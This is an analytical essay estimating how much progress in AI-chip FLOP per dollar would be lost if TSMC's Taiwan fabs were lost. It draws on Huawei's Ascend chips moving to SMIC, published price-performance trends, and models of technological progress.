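Huawei's Ascend 910, released in 2019, briefly matched anything Nvidia sold, on paper. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process, and its top version could perform 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100, released a year later. In 2020 the United States barred foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and the resulting Ascend 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. CSET thinks Huawei probably didn't market it before early 2023.

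The top version of the 910B reached 400 trillion operations per second, a nominal gain of 80 trillion over the chip it replaced. Half of the gain came from a higher clock speed, and a quarter from an extra unit in each core for arithmetic on lists of numbers. The last quarter came from Huawei counting operations it had previously left out. The old chip would have scored 340 trillion under the new method, so the real improvement was 18%.

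Huawei achieved this with 20 to 25 active cores in the 910B, down from 30 to 32 in the original chip. CSET suggests that Huawei either had to switch off some cores because of defects or designed a smaller chip to get more chips from SMIC's limited number of wafers.

Later evidence favours defects as the explanation. According to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the later 910C probably contains two dies like the 910B's, and Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's dies at about 665 mm². The original 910's compute die was 456 mm². If the 910B's die is also about 665 mm², Huawei used 46% more silicon to get 18% more speed, and performance per square millimetre fell by 19%. That estimate is rough, because the 910B has six times as much shared on-chip memory and the original chip kept its input and output circuits on a separate die.

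Huawei moved to an SMIC process in the same 7 nm class as the one it had lost, and the resulting chip was slightly better overall but somewhat worse for its size. The move hurt Huawei because it spent two years getting back to where it started. In that time, Nvidia released the H100 (2022), which was about three times as fast as the A100.

### Huawei's growth since the move

The table continues the comparison in bit-operations. Dates after 2026 are plans, and the last column shows the approximate age of the Nvidia technology that each Huawei chip matches.

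| Year | Huawei's chip | Bit-operations per second (10¹⁵) | Nvidia's chip | Bit-operations per second (10¹⁵) | Nvidia's lead | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ascend 910 | 5 | A100 | 5 | 1.0× | 0 |
| 2022 | 910B | 6.4 | H100 | 16 | 2.5× | 2 |
| 2025 | 910C | 12.8 | B300 | 56 | 4.4× | 3 |
| 2026 | 950DT | 8 | B300 | 56 | 7× | 4–5 |
| 2027 | 960DT | 16 | Rubin | 140 | 9× | 4–5 |
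| 2028 | 970 | 32 | Rubin Ultra | 152 | 5× | 4 |

TrendForce dates mass production of Huawei's 910C to the first quarter of 2025 and puts its performance at roughly 80% of an H100's. Huawei reached that level by placing two dies in one package. Tom's Hardware notes that the 910 series had otherwise barely changed in years.

The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, scores 8 on this measure, 37% below the 910C's 12.8. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, says the 950DT will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or twice as many 4-bit ones. The 910C performs 800 trillion per second, but its operations are 16-bit. The 950DT does have more memory bandwidth and clear advantages for customers who can use narrow formats.

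The reason is probably SMIC's yield. Epoch reports that Huawei shrank the compute dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm² each. In an illustration of the problem, Epoch assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, in which case only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The same defect rate gives 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm², so the smaller dies would double the working silicon from each wafer. (Switching off faulty cores rescues many dies, so actual yields would be higher.)

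Nvidia's lead over Huawei grew from about 2.5 times to 7 times in four years. If Huawei had suffered only a one-time drop, the lead would have stayed at about 2.5 times after 2022. Huawei's best chip improved by about 17% a year from the 910 in 2019 to the 910C in 2025. Nvidia's improved by about 62% a year from the A100 to the B300, the same rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over a much longer period. Huawei's rate rises to about 26% a year if the two years of the transfer are left out and only the step from the 910B to the 910C is counted, but that is a single doubling, and it came from adding a second die.

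Epoch describes Huawei as about four years behind, because the 950DT is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. If anything, this understates the gap, since the 950DT's speed is between those of the H100 and the 2020 A100.

Huawei's Xu promised a new chip every year with double the computing power of the last. In September 2026 the company said the next one, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive early. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) says it will be nine months early, and dientuungdung.vn's *Chip Huawei Ascend 960 về đích sớm ba quý* (2026) gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027. A second version, the 960PR, should follow in the third quarter with twice the 960DT's 4-bit speed, and the 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029.

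Epoch projected that Nvidia's lead in peak speed would reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, apparently based on the older schedule. Its figures imply about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin. If the 960DT arrived on time, it would cut the lead to roughly ninefold.

If Huawei doubled performance every year, it would improve faster than Nvidia's long-run trend, and the gap would start to close. But most of the improvement would have to come from using more silicon, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, while SMIC's next process should raise density by only 20% by 2028. Larger dies have lower yields, and larger packages fail more often and waste more when they do. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

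Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that the method raised the density of a 2026 phone chip by 54% and cut its power use by 41%. AI chips are much larger and hotter, and the first Ascend to use LogicFolding isn't due until 2030.

### What Huawei's customers pay

The move to a weaker foundry has reduced performance per dollar less than performance per chip. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. Huawei hasn't published a price for the 950DT.

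The comparison depends heavily on number format, because the B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT and 2.25 times as fast per dollar. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar, 0.2 gigabytes per second, and memory bandwidth limits many tasks when a model is generating text.

The 8-bit gap of 4.5 times also gives a rough idea of the foundry's share. The B300 has two dies of about 800 mm², so it has twice the silicon. SMIC's newest process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with an estimated 185 million for TSMC's 5 nm process, a factor of 1.6. Those two differences leave a factor of about 1.4 for clock speed, power, design and everything else. At the assumed prices, buyers pay the same $25 per square millimetre for both chips, so the difference in die size cancels out of performance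 per dollar. The remaining gap of 2.25 times is the product of 1.6 from density and about 1.4 from the other factors.

A 950DT at $20,000 would offer about 0.66 times the bit-operations per dollar that Epoch AI's price-performance series lists for an H100 at its 2025 price. Nvidia's A100 offered almost exactly as many per dollar in 2023 as the 950DT would.

Power use is a clearer weakness. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's closest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in one rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the Huawei system uses about four times as much power. Its peak 16-bit speed is only about 1.7 times as high, so each operation takes roughly 2.4 times as much electricity.

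Part of this goes to optical links between racks rather than to the processors, and the 910C is an old design. Chinese customers can also tolerate it more easily than most, because electricity in some regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour by 2025. Tom's Hardware concludes that the approach suits a country with plenty of energy and few advanced chips. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, the loss would be much larger than the price comparison suggests.

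### Why Samsung and Intel would do better than SMIC

Export controls restrict sales to China of the advanced lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns using extreme ultraviolet light, so SMIC has to use older machines that print a fine layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce defects. Epoch expects this to keep SMIC at the density of a 5 nm process until at least the end of the decade.

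Samsung and Intel already have the newer machines and could buy more. This is the most important difference from Huawei's case, because it affects both how good Huawei's chips are and how fast they improve. A foundry that can't move to the next process has to find all its gains elsewhere, so Huawei's slow progress after 2022 is to be expected. It would be wrong to apply the same growth rate to accelerators made by Samsung, which already has a 2 nm process in production.

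Another difference is that export controls also cut Huawei off from foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch considers this shortage the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026, and it probably explains why one version of the 950 has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. After a loss of Taiwan, the foreign memory makers would still be in business, though they would have to replace the parts and packaging they get there.

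Huawei's software is weaker too. Epoch reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, and couldn't complete a training run. Nvidia's chips would run the same software whoever made them. Peak-speed comparisons leave software out, so Huawei's weaker software doesn't inflate the gaps above, but it leaves Huawei's customers worse off than those gaps suggest.

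Prices in China are also a doubtful guide. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the export rules created a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which recently proposed changes would shrink to 3.54-fold. With such weak competition, Huawei could charge more in China than elsewhere. But CSET describes production at SMIC as expensive for Huawei, SMIC and their government backers, so the price may not cover the full cost. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

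Huawei didn't fully lose TSMC in 2020, which makes the case look better than it should. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC supplied 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained in violation of the export controls while SMIC was increasing production. Epoch says Huawei bought them through a shell company. That is more dies than were in all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Even if every chip shipped in 2024 had contained two dies, the two years' shipments would have needed fewer than 2.5 million dies.

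SMIC made some of those dies, but the 910C is weak evidence about SMIC because a teardown of one found TSMC's dies inside. SMIC also can't be the main reason the CloudMatrix uses so much power. The 950 is a better test because it should depend much more on SMIC's wafers. For that chip, Huawei cut the size of the dies by 40%.

### What the moves imply for k

| Move | Process gap | Loss in computing power per dollar | Extra power for the same work | Quality of the comparison |
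|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A9, Samsung or TSMC | Roughly none | About none | 0–10% | Same chip, same phone, few samples |
| Snapdragon 8, Samsung or TSMC | Same label, Samsung weaker | Unknown | 18–43% | Nearly the same chip, maker's claims |
| GeForce cards, Samsung 8 nm or TSMC 5 nm | Nearly two generations | 0–20% | About 60% | Different designs, prices and years |
| Ascend 950DT or Nvidia B300 | About one generation | 2.3–3.4× | Unknown | Different companies, assumed price, trade bans |

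The Snapdragon and GeForce figures fit the cost estimates fairly well. Going back one generation should raise power use by 25% to 43%, and going back two should raise it by 56% to 104%. Prices are known only for the GeForce cards, whose buyers lost more in power than in price. The figures are consistent with a central k of about 1.3 for a substitute one generation behind, and values nearer 1.1 for owners with spare electricity.

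Huawei's 2.3 to 3.4 is well above the range of 1.1 to 1.6. Much of the difference comes from Huawei's designs and the lithography ban, but the yield problem could recur at Samsung or Intel. If their defect rates on large dies stayed as high as SMIC's appear to be, Nvidia would also have to use smaller dies. A lag of one generation could then mean a k of around 2, though k would reach 3 only if several failures happened together.

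A reasonable estimate for a transfer is about two years from the decision to the first product, and two and a half years to large volumes. Huawei's move to SMIC is a somewhat pessimistic guide, because SMIC was still developing its 7 nm process when the work began. But transfers after a loss of Taiwan could be slower because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would all need help from Samsung's and Intel's engineers at once. A company that already has a version of its chip at Samsung, as Tesla plans to with AI5, could skip most of the redesign and would wait mainly for wafers.

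## How many years of progress the drop is worth

If losing Taiwan's leading-edge processes makes computing 1.3 times as expensive, FLOP per dollar falls back to an earlier level. The amount of progress lost depends on how fast FLOP per dollar had been growing. It is about five months if FLOP per dollar had been doubling every year, and almost four years if it had been doubling every decade.

### How fast FLOP per dollar has grown

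In 2022 Epoch AI merged two existing collections of GPU prices and speeds. It kept 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and dropped older ones because it couldn't verify their speeds. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of 32-bit operations per second per dollar gave a doubling time of 2.46 years. Earlier 32-bit estimates for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

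The same study found a doubling time of 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models, and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. For AI, Epoch AI preferred a figure of about 2.5 years to the 2.07, because the sample was small and AI laboratories may have started buying better GPUs as their budgets grew. A laboratory that switches to higher-end GPUs can get more FLOP per dollar even if GPUs as a whole aren't improving any faster.

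The 49% growth rate comes from a 2026 series based on chip sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI adds up the peak bit-operations per second of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, and divides the total by what buyers paid for them in 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in larger numbers therefore count for more. The line fitted to the 12 quarters gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Without the adjustment for inflation, growth was 45% a year.

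Three years is a short period, and the growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as most spending shifted to Blackwell chips. From the first quarter to the last, it rose by a factor of 2.5, which is about 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. The fitted line is steeper because most of the growth came late. A longer comparison supports the fitted line's faster rate. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

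Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, at launch prices, operations per second per dollar for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew by 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% in 32-bit from 2007 to 2025. Speed alone grew considerably faster, but launch prices rose by about 15% a year. For each year's fastest GPU, growth per dollar was two to three percentage points lower, since the fastest GPUs are also the most expensive.

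Prices are the weak point of these estimates. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found usable prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs.

| Trend in FLOP per dollar | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24–2.72) |
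| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) |
| Epoch AI, best GPU each month, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 26% | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit with sparsity | 2007–2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4–2.3) |

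Much of the difference between the studies' estimates probably comes from what each one measured, rather than from faster progress since 2021. In 32-bit arithmetic, the estimates for 2006–2021 and 2007–2025 are nearly identical. The faster rates are for the narrower number formats that AI uses, where Tensor Cores have helped most.

The most relevant doubling time for AI accelerators is therefore between 1.7 and 2.1 years. The 1.7-year figure matches k best, since both measure bit-operations per dollar for recent chips. The 2.46-year figure from 2022 is a useful cautious alternative, in case progress over the last few years was unusually fast.

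### Converting the drop into years

If FLOP per dollar doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(Y/T) in Y years. The years lost are the value of Y at which this growth equals the drop k:

$$2^{Y/T} = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y = T \log_2 k = \frac{\ln k}{g}$$

| Drop in FLOP per dollar (k) | T = 1.7 years | T = 2.07 years | T = 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
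| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The cost-based estimate of k for a substitute one process generation behind was 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 1.6. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, that equals 0.64 years of progress, or about eight months, with a range of 0.2 to 1.2 years. At a doubling time of 2.46 years, the central estimate rises to 0.9 years and the top of the range to 1.7.

Losing a generation of manufacturing technology would set Nvidia's GB300 back to roughly the level of the GB200, which went on sale about half a year earlier. The GB300 scores 2.33 in Epoch AI's table, and dividing that by 1.3 gives 1.79, almost the same as the GB200's 1.76.

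The formula assumes smooth growth, so it gives an average over fast and slow periods. The average chip score, weighted by spending, was about 2.3 at the end of 2025. A 1.3-fold drop then would have set buyers back about seven months, to that spring. But in the third quarter of 2024 the average was only 1.03, after a long stretch with little growth. The same drop at that point would have put FLOP per dollar below every earlier quarter in the series, a setback of at least a year and a half.

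The estimates of k include electricity and buildings, while the trend includes only the price of the chip. Performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar, so a trend in total cost would probably be a little steeper, and the drop would then equal slightly fewer years of progress.

### Buyers limited by power or memory

A data-centre owner with a fixed power supply may care more about operations per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed per watt of each year's fastest GPU grew by 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Going back one process generation would raise power use by 25% to 43%, undoing 0.5 to 0.8 years of that progress.

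The result for memory bandwidth is less reassuring. Across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, so it took about nine years to double. An older process would affect this measure only by raising the accelerator's price. If Nvidia kept the same margin in dollars, the price would rise by 3%, which is equivalent to losing roughly five months of progress in bandwidth per dollar. If it kept the same percentage margin, the price would rise by 17%, equivalent to losing two years.

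The two-year figure is uncertain, because individual GPUs vary a lot around the trend and a 17% increase is at the high end of what Nvidia would probably charge. Still, a modest price increase can undo a lot of progress when the product improves slowly.

### Why two years behind on the process costs less than two years

There is another way to reach a number of years, starting from the node lag L and the node share f. Suppose the growth rate g is the sum of a process part, fg, and a design part, (1 − f)g. If the process falls back by L years and designs stay as good as they would have been, buyers lose only the process part:

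$$\ln k = f g L \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y = \frac{\ln k}{g} = fL$$

For example, if chip processes account for 40% of growth in FLOP per dollar and fall back two years, buyers lose 0.8 years of progress.

At a growth rate of 49% a year, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 2.2 in two years. With f at its central estimate of 25%, better processes contribute a factor of 1.22 and better designs contribute the remaining 1.82. A chip with the newest design on a two-year-old process therefore loses only the factor of 1.22, which is half a year of growth at the usual rate. It would lose two full years of growth only if better designs had contributed nothing.

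This calculation assumes that the design gains would work on the older process, which is only partly true of matrix units. It also assumes that each year of process development contributes about equally. Recent generations have brought smaller gains, so f × L may somewhat overstate the loss from a lag of one recent generation.

The assumption that designs don't fall behind is more worrying. Engineers who spend their time moving existing chips to Samsung or Intel can't spend the same hours improving the next ones. If designs fall back by D years as well, the total becomes:

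$$Y = fL + (1-f)D$$

With f at 25%, losing one year of design progress adds 0.75 years, more than the 0.63 years lost from a process 2.5 years behind. Nvidia can afford to hire a second team for the transfer and can probably keep most of its design programme going, but a smaller company might not. If D is small, the process still accounts for most of the loss, but it wouldn't take much disruption to the design teams to double the years lost.

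### Comparing the two estimates

The table uses the ranges from the earlier sections. The column based on k assumes a doubling time of 1.7 years, and the column based on f and L assumes no loss of design progress.

| Node lag | Years lost, from k | Years lost, from f × L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | — | 0.15–0.36 (central 0.25) |
| 2.5 years, one generation | 0.2–1.2 (central 0.64) | 0.4–0.9 (central 0.63) |
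| 5 years, two generations | 0.2–2.0 | 0.75–1.8 (central 1.25) |

The near-perfect agreement between the central estimates for one generation is weak evidence that they are right, because the two methods share important inputs. The cost-based range for f came from the same power penalty as k. Both methods also depend on the growth rate, which does not appear in f × L but is needed to calculate f. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.46 years and the contribution from better processes stays the same, f rises from 25% to about 36%, and the years lost rise to 0.9 under both methods.

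A better check uses only the process's share of growth in peak performance. That share, 15% to 50%, came mainly from Nvidia's specifications and from estimates of density and power, rather than from the cost of an accelerator. Multiplying it by a lag of 2.5 years gives 0.4 to 1.25 years. This largely overlaps the 0.2 to 1.2 years from the cost estimates, although peak performance doesn't include the price of the wafer.

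The estimate from k also includes a weaker foundry's poor yields and higher wafer prices, while f × L includes only the loss from using an older process. If Samsung or Intel had serious trouble making large dies, k could be around 2 even if their processes were only one generation behind. The loss would then be 1.7 to 2.5 years, depending on the doubling time, and f × L would leave out most of it.

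Without such a failure, the best estimate is that a substitute one generation behind would lose seven or eight months of progress. Anything from about two months to a year and a half seems plausible, given uncertainty about both the drop and the trend. A substitute two generations behind would probably lose a little over a year.

### The wait for replacement chips

Moving a chip to another foundry would take about two years to the first product and two and a half to large volumes. Adding this temporary wait to the years lost, for a total setback of three years in price-performance, would be misleading because the drop would remain after the replacement chips arrived.

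Suppose buyers can get only 2026-quality chips for the first 2.5 years after the loss. At 49% annual growth, the chips they would otherwise have had by then would offer 2.7 times as much computing per dollar. When the replacements arrive, with k equal to 1.3, computing per dollar roughly doubles at once, and the gap to the old trend shrinks from 2.5 years to about eight months. This recovery requires designers to keep improving their chips during the transfer.

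Adding the two numbers would also count some of the lag twice. The estimates of L compare processes in 2028 or 2029, when the first replacement accelerators could go on sale. They already include the move to a newer process that TSMC's customers would have made in the meantime.

CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out that one manufacturer's logic chips can't directly replace another's in a shortage. Buyers may therefore have to wait even for chips that are just as advanced. By contrast, Blackwell buyers would hardly have to wait if they used TSMC's 4 nm fab in Arizona, but its process might be two generations behind by 2028.

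### Published estimates of the setback

Published figures range from one year to 15, but they don't all measure the same thing. In May 2023 Kyung Kye-hyun, then head of Samsung's chip division, said its foundry technology was one to two years behind TSMC's, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Declares to Surpass TSMC Within 5 Years*. This is an estimate of L and, with f at 25%, implies a loss of three to six months of progress in FLOP per dollar. The remark is old, and Kyung had an interest in making the gap sound small. He also predicted that Samsung could take the lead once TSMC reached 2 nm, but Samsung's yields so far don't support that.

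*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up to TSMC. The post doesn't explain what catching up means, and the meaning changes the result a great deal:

| What the 20 months could measure | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Gap in manufacturing technology (L) | About five months of FLOP per dollar lost |
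| Gap in FLOP per dollar | k of about 2 |
| Time needed to replace TSMC's production | A wait, with no particular value of k |

The first meaning fits the wording best. On that reading, 20 months would be within the range for L, below the central estimate of 2.5 years. If the figure refers to production instead, it is close to the time needed to move a design to another foundry.

The same post cites a much gloomier prediction, that global microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years." This prediction is about output, and factories could make as few processors as they did in 2002 while making far better ones. If it were about technology, buyers would lose at least 20 years of progress and k would be between 280 and 3,500, which is impossible to reconcile with the processes Samsung and Intel already have in production.

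Fifteen years looks far too long for AI accelerators, even as a claim about output. If Samsung reaches its goal for Taylor, that plant alone will start about as many wafers as AI chips take from TSMC's N3 lines in 2026, by the lowest estimate. Delays, poor yields or a lack of materials from Taiwan would have to last a very long time to keep accelerator production at a small fraction of its present level into the 2040s, especially since accelerator buyers can outbid almost everyone else for wafers.

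Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* reports that a researcher connected with the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs, suggested a single missile strike there could stop iPhone production for several years. Apple would face the same kind of wait as Nvidia, because its phone processors also depend on TSMC. This is another estimate of output, so the length of the wait doesn't indicate how good the next processor would be once another foundry could make it.

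## Whether progress afterwards slows or only starts from a lower level

Losing seven or eight months of progress in FLOP per dollar would be a fairly small setback if it stayed that size. It would stay that size if Samsung's and Intel's processes then improved as fast as TSMC's would have. On a log scale, FLOP per dollar would follow a line parallel to the old trend and slightly below it.

The gap could also close if the remaining foundries improved faster than TSMC would have. FLOP per dollar would then climb more steeply until it met the old trend. If they instead improved permanently more slowly than TSMC would have, the slope of the trend would change. Buyers would fall a little further behind the old trend every year, and these added losses would eventually exceed the initial drop.

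### A formula for the gap

The growth rate g has a part that comes from better processes, g_n, and a part that comes from better designs, g − g_n. Let t be the number of years since replacement chips reached the market, and let g_n′ be process growth after the loss. If designs keep improving at their old rate, the trends with and without the loss are:

$$\ln P_{\text{old}}(t) = a + g\,t$$

$$\ln P_{\text{new}}(t) = a - fgL + (g - g_n + g_n')\,t$$

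The term fgL is the initial drop from using a process L years behind. Subtracting the new trend from the old one gives the gap in logarithms, and dividing by g converts it to years of progress:

$$D(t) = fL + t\,\frac{g_n - g_n'}{g}$$

Suppose that improvements in chip processes account for 40% of growth in computing power per dollar, the substitute process is two years behind, and process growth then halves. Buyers start 0.8 years behind, which is 40% of two years. Halving process growth removes 20% of total growth, so they lose another 0.2 years each year and are 1.8 years behind after five years. After four years, slower growth accounts for more of the gap than the lower starting level does.

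Process growth before the loss was g_n = fg. If it falls by a fraction s, the formula becomes D(t) = f(L + st), where L + st is the node lag t years later. The slope term, st, exceeds the level term, L, after L/s years, whatever the value of f. One can therefore tell whether growth in FLOP per dollar has slowed by checking whether the remaining foundries are falling further behind where TSMC would have been.

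The next table uses the central estimates, f = 25% and L = 2.5 years.

| Process growth after the loss | Years behind at first | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 25% slower | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Halved | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Stopped | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Halving process growth would cut growth in FLOP per dollar from 49% to 42% a year. Stopping it altogether would cut it to 35%, because design would still supply three quarters of the old growth. The 35% figure is probably too optimistic over ten years, because designers need room on the chip for new arithmetic units. Huawei's best chip improved by only 17% a year around its move to SMIC, though Huawei had other problems too.

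### Trends that recover and trends that don't

Statisticians often describe a technology's cost with a fixed time trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare it with a random walk with drift:

$$\text{fixed trend:}\quad y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

$$\text{random walk:}\quad y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and e and n are random shocks. With a fixed trend, a shock affects only the year in which it happens, and cost returns to the trend line the next year. Taken literally, this means the industry would recover from the loss of TSMC almost at once, which is hard to believe. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock changes the level of cost permanently. The average rate of progress stays the same, so the new trend runs parallel to the old one.

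Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts on 53 technologies and found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods. In their data, the natural logarithm of a transistor's cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year over 38 years, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The expected 1.3-fold increase in cost is 0.26 on this scale, or about one standard deviation, which is the size of an ordinary bad year. A bad year also tended to make the next one slightly worse. With the effect they estimate for transistors, a 1.3-fold increase would grow to nearly 1.4-fold before costs resumed their usual decline.

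So the transistor industry has been through shocks of this size before without a lasting change in its rate of progress, but those shocks didn't remove the leading manufacturer. The random walk assumes μ is constant, but Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some technologies in their data had structural breaks, where the trend changed.

Detecting a change in slope from price data alone would be very slow. If process growth halved, growth in FLOP per dollar would fall by 0.05 a year in logarithms. With yearly noise of 0.24, that difference would take about 90 years to reach two standard errors. FLOP per dollar may be less noisy than transistor costs, but anyone who wants an answer within a decade would do better to watch when new process nodes enter production and how good they are.

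### Learning from output

Another theory is that manufacturers get better by making things. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write the relationship in yearly changes:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \omega\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

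The variable x is the logarithm of cumulative output, ω measures how strongly cost responds to it, and η is a random shock. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, the predicted change in cost is ωr every year, the same as under a time trend with μ = ωr.

Under Wright's law, any of the three paths is possible, depending on what happens to output. Suppose cumulative output had been growing by about 22% a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.2). Falling back 2.5 years on the process would then equal losing 39% of accumulated experience. If yearly output returned to its old path at once, new experience would soon outweigh the loss, and the lag would shrink to about nine months after five years and three months after ten. If output instead restarted 39% lower and grew at its old rate, the lag would stay at 2.5 years. If output grew more slowly from then on, progress would also be slower.

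AI companies would want to buy as many chips as before, so output would probably recover strongly once Samsung and Intel had enough factories. But building them would take several years, and the lag could grow in the meantime.

The evidence for Wright's law is of limited help here. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six theories on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with a simple time trend close behind. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two theories nearly indistinguishable. Their forecasts would differ most after a collapse in output, but Nagy and colleagues note that yearly output rarely fell much in their data. Cause and effect are also uncertain because, as Lafond and colleagues point out, falling prices can increase output as well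 as result from it.

### Learning from research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, explain progress by research effort instead. They measure the semiconductor industry's effort as its research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. By that measure it had risen 18-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher was therefore contributing a smaller and smaller percentage improvement, and this research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. One model that fits the pattern is

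$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha A^{-\beta} S$$

A is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, S is research effort, and α is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 0.2 for chips. Steady progress requires ever more research. In the long run, the growth rate of A equals the growth rate of S divided by β, so research that grows by 7% a year supports technological growth of 35% a year.

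In this model, progress slows permanently only if research effort *grows* more slowly than before. If its growth fell from 7% to 3.5% a year, progress would eventually slow by half. A one-time loss of researchers slows progress immediately, but the old rate gradually returns because ideas are easier to find when the technology is less advanced.

The recovery would be very slow. The next table shows the equation's solutions for a one-time loss of research, after which research resumes its 7% growth. The years behind are for process technology and are in addition to the initial node lag.

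| Years after the loss | A quarter of research lost: growth as a share of the old rate | Years behind | Half of research lost: growth as a share of the old rate | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 81% | 1.1 | 59% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.9 | 67% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 92% | 3.0 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Eventually | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 9.9 |

Most forecasts of computing power are useful for at most ten years, and over that period this would be hard to tell from a lasting slowdown. The loss is smaller when measured in FLOP per dollar. With f at 25%, losing half of all research would set progress back an extra year after ten years, and losing a quarter would set it back about half a year.

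TSMC's share of useful chip research is unknown, but it seems to be less than half. Bloom and colleagues count research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world, and most of these companies would still exist after the loss. Samsung, Intel and TSMC also solve many of the same problems separately, so losing one of them would reduce new knowledge by less than its share of research spending.

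### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Without TSMC's research in Taiwan, its Arizona fabs would be stuck on N3 or 4 nm and would soon be of little use for new accelerators. Samsung and Intel develop their own processes and would keep their research teams, but they may not be as good as TSMC at developing new ones.

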